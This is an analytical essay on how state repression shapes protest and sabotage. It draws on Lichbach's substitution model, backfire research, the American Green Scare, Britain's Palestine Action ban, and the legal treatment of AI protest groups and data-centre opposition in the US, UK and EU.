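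This example simplifies Lichbach's model by following 100 individual activists instead of a group, and all the numbers are invented. Each activist marches, commits sabotage or stays at home, depending on which has the highest benefit after subtracting losses. Staying at home is worth 0. Marching has a benefit of 5 and a loss of 2 in time and trouble, which leaves 3. Sabotage has a benefit of 9, because it gets more attention, and a loss of 8, mostly from the risk of prison. That leaves 1, so everyone marches.

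Now suppose the police start arresting marchers, and the cost of marching rises from 2 to 6. Marching is now worth −1, and someone who only compared costs and benefits would switch to sabotage. But most people think sabotage is wrong. If this belief adds 5 to the cost of sabotage for 90 of the 100 activists, they will stay at home, and the other 10 will become saboteurs.

| Government policy | Value of marching | Value of sabotage to the 10 | Value of sabotage to the 90 | Result |
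|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves marchers alone | 3 | 1 | −4 | 100 march |
| Arrests marchers | −1 | 1 | −4 | 10 commit sabotage, 90 stay at home |
| Arrests marchers and raises the cost of sabotage to 10 | −1 | −1 | −6 | 100 stay at home |
| Arrests marchers but makes concessions that raise the benefit of marching to 8 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 100 march |

In the second row, the number of active people falls by 90 per cent, but the number committing sabotage rises from zero to 10. Officials could call this a success or a disaster, depending on whether they count all activists or only saboteurs. Making sabotage harder or riskier without arresting marchers would have kept all 100 activists marching.

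Lichbach also concluded that consistent government policies reduce dissent and inconsistent ones increase it. A government is inconsistent if, for example, it negotiates with marchers one month and arrests them the next.

Some evidence from real conflicts supports substitution. Moore (1998), in *Repression and Dissent*, tested it on sequences of events rather than yearly totals, so that he could see what dissidents did after the state responded to them. The data supported Lichbach's substitution theory but not two rival theories, one that the type of regime determines the response and another that repression reduces dissent at first and increases it later.

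The model treats the government's behaviour as given, which is a weakness. *Protest, Deterrence and Escalation* (2009) points out that governments also choose their tactics strategically, and therefore models repression as a game between the government and the movement. A government that expects arrests to produce saboteurs may decide not to arrest anyone. The cases in which it does make arrests may therefore be unusual, with a government that already feels secure or already expects violence.

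### When punishment causes outrage

In Lichbach's model, an arrest matters only because it makes a tactic more burdensome, but an arrest can also anger other people. *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events* (Hess and Martin, 2006) argues that repression backfires only if an audience sees it as unjust and news of it reaches enough receptive people that the authorities have to take their outrage into account.

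The 1991 massacre in Dili, the capital of East Timor, met both conditions. Indonesian troops opened fire on a funeral procession that had become a protest against Indonesia's occupation. Only local survivors had witnessed earlier massacres in East Timor, and few people abroad heard their accounts. This time Western journalists were present and got out with film. Indonesian officials said 19 people had died and later raised the figure to 50, while an independent commission estimated 271. Support for East Timor grew abroad, and the country became independent in 2002.

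An ordinary arrest can also backfire. In 1972 American police arrested John Richardson, a doctor who was treating cancer patients with laetrile, and the movement for alternative cancer therapies grew enormously, even though laetrile does not cure cancer. Backfire is therefore evidence that people thought an arrest was unfair, but not of whether the movement was right.

Authorities know that repression can backfire and try to prevent a backlash. Hess and Martin list five methods: covering up what happened, stigmatising the target, reinterpreting the event as self-defence or normal policing, getting experts or officials to endorse it, and intimidating or bribing witnesses. *When repression backfires* (Martin, 2026), an updated account, adds that violence against a violent opponent causes less outrage, which is one reason governments call their opponents terrorists. An extremist label can therefore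 make later arrests easier to defend, even if it has little effect by itself.

Hess and Martin chose cases in which repression had backfired and compared them only briefly with cases where it hadn't, so their work can't show how often repression backfires. Martin acknowledges that repression often works as intended. *After the Massacre* (2006) examined 31 brutal repressions and found that news usually spread widely enough, and enough leadership survived, for people to organise protests in response. However, responses to massacres are a poor guide to how people respond to fines and injunctions.

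Repression through the courts probably causes less outrage than repression by soldiers. Hess and Martin cite earlier research suggesting that legal repression weakens movements without provoking the anger that violence does. A trial may take years, few people watch it, and the defendant gets a lawyer. Most people will also think it fair to punish someone who broke the law, even if they sympathise with that person's reasons.

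### How the public reacts to punishment and policing

A German experiment tested whether sympathisers give activists more support when the government treats them harshly. Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, told 1,132 people about Last Generation, a climate group known for its road blockades. Half then read about a strict government response, in which politicians condemned the group and a court sentenced a member to eight months in prison. The other half read about sympathetic politicians and courts that had ruled in activists' favour. Everyone then decided how they would split 100 euros between themselves and Last Generation if they won a real raffle, which had one winner.

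Among people who wanted stronger climate policies, donations were slightly lower in the strict version, although the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). The researchers had expected this group to donate more. Donations also fell among people who thought climate policy already went too far, by a statistically significant amount.

Hess and Martin's first condition was mostly unmet. Even among participants who wanted stronger climate policies and considered the government strict, only 39 per cent thought its response to the movement was inappropriate.

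Those who did see an injustice gave more. In the researchers' statistical model, among people who considered the response very strict, those who rated it one point less appropriate on a seven-point scale gave about 5.40 euros more to Last Generation. This result was exploratory, and people who already liked the group were probably more inclined to think the government was treating it unfairly. But the result fits the theory and suggests that activists gain little from harsh treatment if their tactics have already made them unpopular.

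The donations went to the group that broke the law, so the experiment can't show how a crackdown affects moderate groups in the same movement. It also had no control group that read nothing about the government's response.

The police can make a protest seem more violent just by turning up in large numbers. In *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025), 2,710 Americans saw a news story about a Black Lives Matter march. Everyone saw the same photograph of peaceful protesters, but some also saw armed officers behind barricades and read a sentence about them. On five-point scales, these readers rated the event 0.15 points more violent and the protesters 0.21 points more likely to have violent intentions. Support for the protesters did not measurably change.

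The effects are small, but they came from one sentence and some pictures of police, with no change in what the marchers did. They also suggest that a heavy police response does not always win sympathy for protesters. In Selma the cameras recorded officers beating people, whereas a line of officers behind a barricade gives viewers no violence to condemn and may make them wonder what the police are expecting.

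The effect may depend on how much people trust the police. In an exploratory comparison, white readers became more likely to see the protest as violent, while Black readers' views barely changed. The paper also has data on more than 1,000 real Black Lives Matter protests between 2014 and 2017. About two-thirds had some police presence and 17 per cent had at least one arrest. The protesters' tactics explained only part of this variation, so a moderate group can plan a quiet march and still be unable to control how dangerous it looks on the news.

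### What repression does to committed activists

People who are already in a movement may react to repression very differently from people reading about it. *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action intentions* (Davies-Rommetveit, Douch and colleagues, 2026) surveyed subscribers to Extinction Rebellion UK's mailing list. Britain is a sensible place to study this because arrests are relatively common there and Parliament passed a law in 2023 aimed at disruptive tactics. By one count the paper cites, police made arrests at 17 per cent of British climate protests between 2019 and 2024, compared with an international average of 6.3 per cent.

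The survey, published in Nature Climate Change, had 1,375 usable responses. Police had arrested about 13 per cent of the respondents, and 1 per cent had been to jail. The researchers asked separately about repression respondents had experienced and repression they expected activists to face. They also distinguished lawful action, such as permitted marches, from nonviolent rule-breaking, such as roadblocks.

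People who had experienced more repression were more willing to break the rules. One standard deviation more experience of repression was associated with about 0.3 standard deviations more willingness, even after the researchers accounted for past participation, environmental concern and several other factors. Experience of repression was also slightly, but inconsistently, linked to less willingness to take lawful action.

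Expecting repression was not directly linked to willingness to march or to break the rules, apparently because it aroused feelings with opposing effects. People who expected more repression felt more anger, which was linked to greater willingness to do both, and more contempt, which was linked only to greater willingness to break the rules. They also felt more fear, which was linked to less willingness to break the rules.

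All of these indirect links were weak. Multiplying the coefficients along each path to rule-breaking gives roughly +0.02 standard deviations for anger, +0.03 for contempt and −0.02 for fear. Anger and contempt together therefore slightly outweighed fear in this sample, but a modest change in the sample could reverse that.

People who had experienced repression were also a little less afraid, perhaps because a night in a police cell is less bad than people imagine. But reduced fear accounts for only about 2 per cent of the link the study found between experiencing repression and being willing to break the rules, so it can't be the main explanation for their defiance.

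The researchers acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't establish cause. The causation behind the main result may also run the other way, since the police arrest people who are willing to sit in roads. Someone who has already decided to break the law may also describe the authorities as contemptible to justify it.

The sample is another problem, because fewer than 1 in 100 of the 160,103 subscribers invited ended up in the analysis. Their median age was 63, and many were retired and had no employer to worry about. The invitation also didn't reach people who had left the mailing list out of fear. Among younger respondents, experience of repression was associated with less willingness to take lawful action. This finding was unexpected and needs replication, but if it holds up, it would be bad for moderate groups.

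Studies that include people who aren't committed activists find less defiance of repression. *A fight against all odds* describes two experiments with 443 British residents that used fictional news articles to make repression seem more or less likely. The articles changed how risky people thought protest was but had no direct effect on their willingness to take part. Davies-Rommetveit and colleagues cite *System Change, not Climate Change*, a study of 18,746 people in 12 countries, as evidence that repression deters protest.

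Repression may have both deterred some British climate activists from disruptive protest and pushed others towards different tactics. Extinction Rebellion announced at the end of 2022 that it would pause actions that disrupted the public, and Just Stop Oil disbanded in 2025. Some activists have turned to secret sabotage, where they are less likely to be caught. Repression was probably not the only reason for these changes, since Just Stop Oil said it was stopping because the government had adopted its original demand to end new oil and gas licences.

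### The American prosecutions after 2001

From the mid-1990s, small cells calling themselves the Earth Liberation Front and Animal Liberation Front set fire to American businesses and research sites that they blamed for harming nature or animals. Their best-known target was a ski resort at Vail, Colorado, in 1998. The fires caused many millions of dollars in damage but killed nobody. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI made these cells a high priority, and its officials called them the country's leading domestic terrorist threat. Activists named the prosecutions that followed the "Green Scare", after the anti-communist Red Scares.

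The largest investigation was Operation Backfire (the name is unrelated to the research term). It relied on an arsonist who became an informant and secretly recorded his old friends. Police made the first major arrests in December 2005. In 2007 a federal judge in Oregon sentenced ten people, all of whom had pleaded guilty, to about three to thirteen years in prison. For some of them, she applied a terrorism provision that allowed longer sentences.

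In a second case, activists went to prison for running a campaign, without having set fire to anything. In 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted six people from Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, a campaign against an animal-testing company. The campaign's website had published employees' personal details and encouraged people to harass them. The six received prison sentences of one to six years. Later in 2006, Congress strengthened the law used against them and put the word "terrorism" in its title.

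The crackdown on the targeted groups "destroyed the movement", according to a press note for the political scientist Thomas Zeitzoff's book *No Option But Sabotage*, posted on the blog Class Struggle Ecology (2026). Zeitzoff conducted more than 150 interviews with activists, experts and law enforcement officers, and found that the terrorism label disrupted recruitment networks, put people off taking part and drove activists underground.

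Prosecutors may get too much credit for destroying the cell at the centre of Operation Backfire, which had stopped setting fires in 2001, four years before the arrests. Its members may have stopped because they feared getting caught, were tired of one another, or worried about how arson would look after 11 September. The informant probably did more lasting damage to trust. A secret cell can recruit only people its members trust, and after 2005 any old friend might be secretly recording them.

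Some of the pressure reached lawful groups. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general criticised FBI investigations involving Greenpeace and the animal rights group PETA, among others. The FBI had classified some cases of nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which put people on a watchlist. The inspector general did not find that the FBI had targeted the groups simply for their opinions. No good estimate exists of how many people avoided environmental groups as a result.

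Fear did not end open protest. In August and September 2011, police arrested more than 1,200 people outside the White House during two weeks of sit-ins against the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Those protesters acted in daylight, gave their names and mostly risked a small fine, so what happened to the arsonists may have seemed irrelevant to them. Zeitzoff's finding that people were discouraged from taking part is more convincing for those close to the underground groups than for the environmental movement as a whole.

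The effect of prosecutions on the wider movement is the hardest part to judge. In 2008, at the height of the prosecutions of animal rights radicals, more than 60 per cent of California's voters approved a measure against cramped cages for farm animals, with backing from the moderate Humane Society of the United States. The prosecutions did not make it impossible for moderates to win. They may have helped the moderates by removing an embarrassment, or lost them votes they didn't need, but one ballot result is not enough to tell which.

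American prosecutors have since used terrorism charges against another movement. In March 2026 a federal jury in Texas convicted nine people on various charges, including providing material support to terrorists. The case concerned a July 2025 demonstration at an immigration detention centre where someone shot a police officer. The attorney general, Pam Bondi, said the verdict "will not be the last".

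### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Palestine Action was a British group that damaged the property of arms companies it linked to Israel. In June 2025 its members broke into an air force base and sprayed paint on military aircraft. The government banned the group in July, after a string of protests at a military site and defence contractors (Al-Monitor, *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court*, 2026). Belonging to the group or inviting support for it became a crime punishable by up to 14 years in prison. Displaying a sign in support of it carries a sentence of up to six months.

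The group's co-founder, Huda Ammori, challenged the ban. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), her lawyers told the Supreme Court that the authorities had assessed only 3 of the group's 385 actions over five years as terrorism. The Home Office replied that serious damage to property can be terrorism even if nobody intends to endanger life, and rejected the description of Palestine Action as nonviolent. The two sides were partly addressing different questions: how typical the most serious attacks were, and whether a few such attacks are enough to justify a ban.

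Judges have also disagreed about the ban. In February 2026 the High Court ruled it unlawful, finding that it was disproportionate and that the home secretary had failed to follow her own policy. Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal finds proscription of Palestine Action lawful* (2026) reports that five Court of Appeal judges rejected both conclusions on 15 June and held that the home secretary's decision struck a fair balance between protest rights and the interests of the community. Prosecutions then resumed, according to Brussels Signal's *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action terror ban as prosecutions resume* (2026). The Supreme Court heard Ammori's appeal on 4 and 5 November and had not announced a ruling by early December.

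The ban made it illegal for Palestine Action to recruit, raise money or organise under its own name. That would severely weaken any group, but it doesn't show that sabotage has fallen. Former members could continue without a name, and Lichbach's model suggests that some might. Researchers would need to compare the number of attacks on arms companies before and after the ban, and changes in the war in Gaza would complicate that comparison.

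Public defiance of the ban on Palestine Action has been easier to see. The Supreme Court heard that police had made more than 3,000 arrests since the ban. Police arrested 27 people outside the court on the first day of the hearing. In July, The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* (2026) reported more than 70 arrests outside another London court on suspicion of supporting the group. Euronews' *UK Supreme Court to hear appeal against ban on Palestine Action group* (2026) concluded that the ban had not quelled support.

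The rise in arrests after Palestine Action was banned in July 2025 looks like backfire, at least among people willing to be arrested. But some of the rise was automatic, because holding a sign in support of the group was legal before the ban. Arrest figures also leave out people who were deterred, such as a teacher who stops attending lawful marches for Palestinians in case somebody nearby holds a sign supporting the group.

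The defiance was also milder than the group's own protests. Lichbach's model predicts that protesters will move towards violence when the state punishes peaceful protest, but many of Palestine Action's new supporters seem to have done nothing more aggressive than hold up a sign. They were largely people who hadn't joined the group's protests before, and many would presumably never have broken into a factory.

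Observers disagree about whether the ban is unjust. Two Jewish organisations told the Supreme Court that the group had attacked Jewish charities and businesses and that lifting the ban would revive a dangerous movement. An alliance of other Jewish groups called the claim that the group had targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy". Liberty (2026), a civil liberties organisation, also intervened in the case. The dispute began with arms factories but now also involves people whose main interest is the right to protest.

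That wider interest doesn't necessarily help Palestinians. A person can oppose the ban and have no view on British arms exports. News about the arrests may also displace coverage of Gaza, much as the riots of the 1960s shifted headlines from civil rights to disorder. The war itself influences opinion so much that general polls about Israel can't show the ban's effect.

### What juries have decided

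British prosecutors have had trouble with several recent protest cases. In one, 25 defendants known as the Filton 25 faced charges over an August 2024 break-in at a factory near Bristol that belongs to Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company. In February 2026 a jury cleared six of them of aggravated burglary, and prosecutors then dropped that charge against 18 others.

Eight more defendants went on trial in June. After deliberating for over 37 hours, the jury convicted one of criminal damage and could not agree on the other seven. Those seven were not acquitted and may face a retrial, although the left-wing outlet Novara Media titled its report *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026). According to the defendants' defence committee, a court had also sentenced four other activists as terrorists, although they were convicted only of criminal damage.

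These verdicts don't show what the jurors thought of the ban, because the break-in happened almost a year before it and the jurors had to decide what particular people had done. None of the eight defendants in the second trial had been inside the factory. Doubts about the evidence could explain the result even if the jurors had no sympathy for the cause.

A handful of famous climate cases also can't show how juries usually treat protesters, because groups publicise their acquittals more eagerly than their convictions. For example, on 25 November 2026 a jury acquitted five Extinction Rebellion activists of conspiring to damage the London headquarters of Rupert Murdoch's newspapers, where protesters had broken windows in 2022. One defendant said the prosecution had no evidence of a conspiracy, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory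 for common sense”* (2026).

An acquittal may also come too late to undo the deterrent effect of a prosecution, because someone considering a similar protest might reasonably fear the wait for a verdict more than the sentence. The Extinction Rebellion defendants waited more than four years for their verdict, and some of the Filton defendants spent up to 18 months in prison before theirs.

### Why the two crackdowns had different results

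The American and British governments both used terrorism powers against groups that mainly damaged property. The results so far look quite different.

| | American prosecutions after 2001 | Ban on Palestine Action |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | Lost leading members and mutual trust, though the central cell had already stopped its arsons | Cannot organise openly; effect on sabotage unknown |
| Wider participation | Discouraged people close to the underground; mass civil disobedience took place by 2011 | More than 3,000 arrests; number of people deterred unknown |
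| Cause | No clear effect; moderates won a major animal welfare vote in 2008 | No clear effect on policy towards Israel; more attention to protest rights |

Hess and Martin's conditions explain much of the difference. The Americans were on trial for arson, which few people think should go unpunished. Sympathisers could write to the prisoners or raise money for lawyers, but to join them in the offence they would have had to commit arson themselves. Under the British ban, anyone could commit an offence by holding up a cardboard sign, and the police had to make the arrests in public.

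Gandhi chose salt for his 1930 campaign partly for this reason. Britain had a monopoly on making salt in India, so ordinary people could break the law by boiling seawater. The viceroy, Lord Irwin, worried that arresting Gandhi would offend even people who disagreed with him, and that leaving him alone would make the government look afraid. British police face a smaller version of this problem. Ignoring the signs makes the ban look meaningless, but arresting hundreds of people for holding them can make it look absurd.

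Timing may also explain some of the contrast. The effects of the American cases have had two decades to emerge, while the British ban is less than a year and a half old. The three thousand arrests could be the start of a larger movement, or most of those arrested could stop protesting once they have criminal records. The Supreme Court could also lift the ban before its long-term effects are clear.

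A ban on a radical group is harder for moderate groups to handle than a prosecution for arson, because it limits what they can say. They can condemn an arsonist and carry on with their own work. In Britain, they may lawfully argue that the government should lift the ban on Palestine Action, but their speakers must not invite support for the group.

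## How governments are treating opposition to AI

No government is known to have banned an AI protest group the way Britain banned Palestine Action. American courts have treated people who block AI companies' doors as trespassers, and the one activist known to have gone to jail for it had about a week to serve. But American police and intelligence analysts have begun to write about opposition to AI as a possible source of terrorism, while the federal government widens its campaign against domestic terrorism. State legislatures, meanwhile, have given opponents of data centers some of what they want.

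### The unpublished reports on "anti-tech violent extremism"

In May 2026 the magazine WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the FBI and fusion centers, where federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into…*, the agencies had produced a growing number of reports that appeared to connect hostility to AI with terrorism. WIRED noted that the term "anti-tech violent extremism" appears in no public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism, so the category is probably quite new.

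Analysts at the New York Police Department's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau thought AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" within five years, and that this might set off huge protests, mostly in big cities, which could "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". For this to happen, AI has to cause serious disruption, the disruption has to bring out crowds, and some of the crowds have to turn violent. All of that is possible, but their sentence gives no probability for any of it, and nobody could show it to be wrong for years. The analysts also expected violence to grow out of mass protest, whereas the attacks over AI so far have come from individuals or very small groups.

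The documents cover a wide range of behaviour. The New York bureau highlighted the arrest and trial of Ziz, though the killings linked to Ziz's circle have little to do with AI. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers.

Police can have legitimate reasons to watch a public meeting. It may be crowded or bad-tempered, and someone shot at an Indianapolis councillor's home after he supported a data center. If another councillor were attacked, people would ask why the police hadn't been paying attention. But police can plan for a crowded meeting without mentioning extremism. If an analyst files the meeting under extremism, the next officer to read the file is likely to associate the speakers with violence.

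Screening people by their opinions would also flag far more harmless people than dangerous ones. Suppose 200,000 people speak against data centers in a year and two of them are planning an attack (both numbers are invented). An extraordinarily good screening method might catch both and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the others. That would still be about 2,000 harmless people, so only about one in a thousand people flagged would be dangerous. Real analysts are far less accurate. They would do better to follow up threats, weapons purchases and warnings from acquaintances than to collect opinions.

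OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026), an entry in an international monitor of AI harms, classifies the story as a "hazard" because it concerns possible future violence. The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and other federal crimes. That may be accurate, but a fusion center can write a bulletin about a town hall without investigating anyone.

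### What the White House has ordered

Two White House documents matter more than the unpublished reports because they are instructions to agencies. President Trump signed the first on 25 September 2025, about two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), usually called NSPM-7, is a national security memorandum addressed to four cabinet members. It does not mention AI or data centers.

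In NSPM-7, Trump put the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, FBI-led teams of federal and local investigators, in charge of a national campaign against political violence. They are to investigate people who recruit or radicalise others for violence, and the funders, officers and employees of organisations that aid and abet it. The Treasury is to trace the money and advise banks on reporting suspicious transactions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence, even indirectly.

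In the memorandum, Trump told the attorney general to issue guidance making certain "politically motivated terrorist acts" a priority. His examples include trespass, along with assault, rioting and destruction of property. Taken literally, this could cover AI protesters who sit in front of an office door.

The guidance was narrower. As attorney general, Bondi (2025) gave her own examples in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7*, including rioting, looting, publishing people's private details, and conspiracies to destroy property or attack police, but not trespass. She also restated the legal definition of domestic terrorism, which requires criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence a government. A sit-in doesn't normally endanger life. A footnote bars opening an investigation based solely on speech, peaceful assembly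 or other activities the First Amendment protects.

In NSPM-7, Trump listed opinions, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", as common threads in violent conduct. He also told the attorney general to identify "recurrent motivations" that would help agencies find violence before it happens. This is not quite an order to investigate people for their opinions, as critics often describe it, but they have a point, because an investigator who follows that instruction will start with people who hold those opinions, nearly all of whom are peaceful. A campaigner who accuses AI companies of risking everyone's lives for profit could easily sound anti-capitalist.

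The second document is the 2026 counterterrorism strategy. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 Counterterrorism Strategy* (Beck, 2026) lists its three main targets: "legacy Islamist terrorists", drug traffickers and international gangs, and violent extremists on the left, such as anarchists and anti-fascists. Opposition to technology is not one of them. The White House also promised not to use counterterrorism powers against Americans "who simply disagree with us".

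In another, much more aggressive passage, quoted by The Washington Times, the government says it will find violent secular political groups whose ideology is "anti-American, radically pro-transgender and anarchist", identify their members, and use law enforcement to "cripple them operationally" before they can kill. Raw Story's headline, *Trump's new counterterrorism strategy promises to neutralize 'secular political groups'* (2026), left out "violent", which makes the plan sound even broader than it is.

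However, officials decide which groups count as violent. A co-founder of Stop AI renounced nonviolence, and the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home had posted on PauseAI's forum. Calling either group violent for those reasons would be unreasonable, but an official who wanted to could try.

The anti-tech category and the presidential documents seem to have developed separately, but a leaked draft of DHS's 2026 threat assessment could link them. *Failure to Protect* (2026), a highly critical report by the Democratic minority of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, notes that the draft names "class-based or economic grievances" as a possible motive for violence but never defines the phrase. It would easily cover anger over lost jobs or a data center's effect on electricity bills.

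### What changes when officials suspect terrorism

The United States has no crime called anti-tech violent extremism and no federal crime called domestic terrorism. Congress has also never given the government a way to ban a domestic group. Trump declared antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation in September 2025, but this did not make membership a crime. An extremism category therefore has most of its effect before charges and after conviction.

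The first step is monitoring. Once a threat has a name, analysts have a reason to collect information about it and a category to file it under. Federal rules require reasonable suspicion of a crime before a federally funded criminal intelligence system can keep a file on a named person, but analysts can avoid this requirement by writing a bulletin about a meeting that names no one.

Agencies then share this information. An officer sent to a quiet protest may have read a bulletin about extremists, and may bring more colleagues than the protest needs. The FBI's budget request for 2027 describes a joint center, with staff from ten agencies, for carrying out NSPM-7. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee also cites leaked emails that suggest the FBI has briefed fusion centers on how to help. Few people in these files will ever find out, so few can correct a mistake.

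Prosecutors have more discretion in choosing charges. Bondi told them to consider about 25 kinds of offence, including assaulting federal officers, racketeering, money laundering and providing material support for terrorism, and to look for tax crimes as well. A conspiracy charge can apply to someone who helped plan a crime but wasn't present when it was committed. *America First Counterterrorism* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, calls the May strategy a "dramatic expansion" in how the government intends to use its counterterrorism powers.

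The largest measurable effect is on prison sentences. Federal guidelines give each crime an offence level, and a first-time offender at level 20 would face a recommended 33 to 41 months. If the terrorism enhancement applies, the level rises by 12, to 32, and the guidelines treat the defendant as having the worst category of criminal record, even if he has none. The recommended range becomes 210 to 262 months, or roughly 17 to 22 years. The assumed criminal record accounts for more than seven years of that. Judges may go below the range, and the maximum sentence for the underlying crime still applies.

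In 2021 a federal judge applied this enhancement to Jessica Reznicek, who had damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline without hurting anyone, and sentenced her to eight years in prison. Her case is a better guide than most to what would happen to someone who sabotaged a data center, because the pipeline, like a data center, was private property that the government considered important.

The enhancement applies only to listed federal felonies, such as arson and bombing, and only if the offender meant to influence a government by intimidation or coercion, or to retaliate against it. It cannot apply to a misdemeanour in a state court. It might not even apply to an attack on a chief executive, unless prosecutors could show that the attacker was trying to pressure the government.

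The Texas case over a demonstration where someone shot a police officer is the main warning about how far terrorism charges can extend beyond the person who used violence. According to the Senate minority report, all the defendants were sentenced to between 30 and 100 years, including people who took no violent action. One man who did not attend got 30 years for moving pamphlets, which prosecutors called a conspiracy to conceal documents. The report comes from political opponents of the administration, and a jury did convict, though several defendants intend to appeal. Even so, volunteers who drive friends to a protest now have some reason to worry that they could be charged for what those friends do there.

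### The AI protesters who were arrested

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of Stop AI's lead organisers, was prosecuted for trespassing and interfering with business, not under terrorism law. On 22 February 2025, members of the group chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, officers told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

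Kaufmyn faced misdemeanour charges carrying up to about a year in jail. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ last year* (2026) reports that she was the first member of the group to stand trial in the city, although police had arrested several since 2024. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defence also subpoenaed Altman, presumably to have him testify about the dangers of AI, but the court threw it out.

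Necessity is a very difficult defence for protesters. California defendants generally have to show that they had no adequate legal alternative, and a prosecutor can point to people who lobby, petition and march about the same danger. Defendants also need a reasonable belief that the crime would help to prevent the harm. They would struggle to explain how closing one office for an afternoon could do that, even if they were sure that superintelligence will kill everyone.

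The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly and, in the prosecutor's words, refusing to disperse "at a riot". The California law on that last offence also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after a warning, and two people are enough to make up an unlawful assembly. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the jury had rejected the idea that protesters could endanger public safety "as a means to an end". A chained door could be dangerous in a fire, but her office didn't mention anyone being hurt in its account.

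Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) reported in August that Kaufmyn's sentence was 14 days, with about a week left after time already served. She had guessed before the trial that she would get around 30 days. The outcome looks like ordinary punishment for planned civil disobedience, because the police gave a warning, the charges described what she had done, and the judge imposed a small fraction of the maximum sentence.

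Her jailing drew far more attention than her trial. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that answered the press release and came to her press conference before the trial. In August, Democracy Now! broadcast her speaking from the county jail, presenting her as the person believed to be the first jailed for protesting the development of AI, then interviewed Connor Leahy, the American head of ControlAI. A lawful lobbying group therefore got national airtime because a member of a more radical group was in jail. This is a small example of how a moderate group can benefit, although nobody measured what viewers thought of either group. Human Rights Research Center's *AI Safety Protester Jailed as Political Pressure and Public Backlash Over AI Intensify* also used her sentence to introduce readers to superintelligence.

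On 10 August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's public-facing lobbying office. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reports that they stayed for two hours with a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future", and that police arrested 13 of them for "unlawful entry". The climate group Sunrise Movement and a campaign called QuitGPT organised the protest. The student Wilkins quotes talked about jobs, drinking water and the industry's money in elections rather than extinction.

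Unlawful entry to a private building in Washington carries up to 180 days in jail, so this too was ordinary trespass enforcement. But the US attorney's office, which is part of the Justice Department, prosecutes most adult crime in the city, whereas Kaufmyn's prosecutor was an elected local official. Washington is therefore where the administration could most easily make an example of people who occupy AI offices, though nothing about the "unlawful entry" charge suggests it has decided to.

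### Laws that protect infrastructure

A government can punish protesters more severely without calling them terrorists, by putting the place where they protest on a list of protected sites. Oklahoma did this in 2017, after the protests against the Dakota Access pipeline in North Dakota. Its list includes refineries, power plants and telephone switching offices. A person who trespasses on one of these sites intending to damage it faces a fine of at least $10,000, and an organisation that conspires with the trespasser can face a fine ten times as large. Well over a dozen states have since adopted similar laws.

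Any of these states could cover AI data centers by adding a few words to its list, if the wording doesn't already cover them. A data center's electrical substation may already be protected. The conspiracy provision should worry moderate groups most, because a group that lent money or a meeting room to people planning a blockade might have to prove that it hadn't known about the plan. The provision would matter much less to a group that clearly forbids lawbreaking and shares no projects with Stop AI.

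Federal law also has a broader definition for use in homeland security. Bondi pointed out that it includes acts "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure or key resources". The government counts information technology as a critical sector. Breaking the cooling system of a large data center might therefore meet this definition even if it put nobody in danger, but blocking the car park would not.

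Britain gave data centres the status of critical national infrastructure in September 2024. That status mainly brings government help with emergencies and security, and does not by itself create a crime. A separate law, the Public Order Act 2023, made it an offence to interfere with "key national infrastructure", punishable by up to 12 months in prison. Its original list covered roads, railways, airports, energy sites and newspaper printing works, but not data centres. Ministers can extend the list by regulation, which is much quicker than passing a new act.

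British terrorism law is also broader than the American definition Bondi used. It covers serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system, if the purpose is to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause. Someone who shut down a data centre to force ministers to ban superintelligence could plausibly meet that definition without endangering anybody. Britain can also ban domestic groups, and together these two powers could turn a small sabotage campaign into a problem for everyone who had publicly supported it.

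In the European Union, national governments make most decisions about protest. EU cybersecurity rules adopted in 2022 impose duties on data centre providers but do not set penalties for protesters. The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism can cover extensive destruction of infrastructure, including information systems, if the destruction is likely to cause major economic loss and is meant to coerce a government or seriously intimidate the public. National authorities can also treat protesters harshly without charging them with terrorism. For example, German prosecutors have used a law on criminal organisations against the climate group Last Generation.

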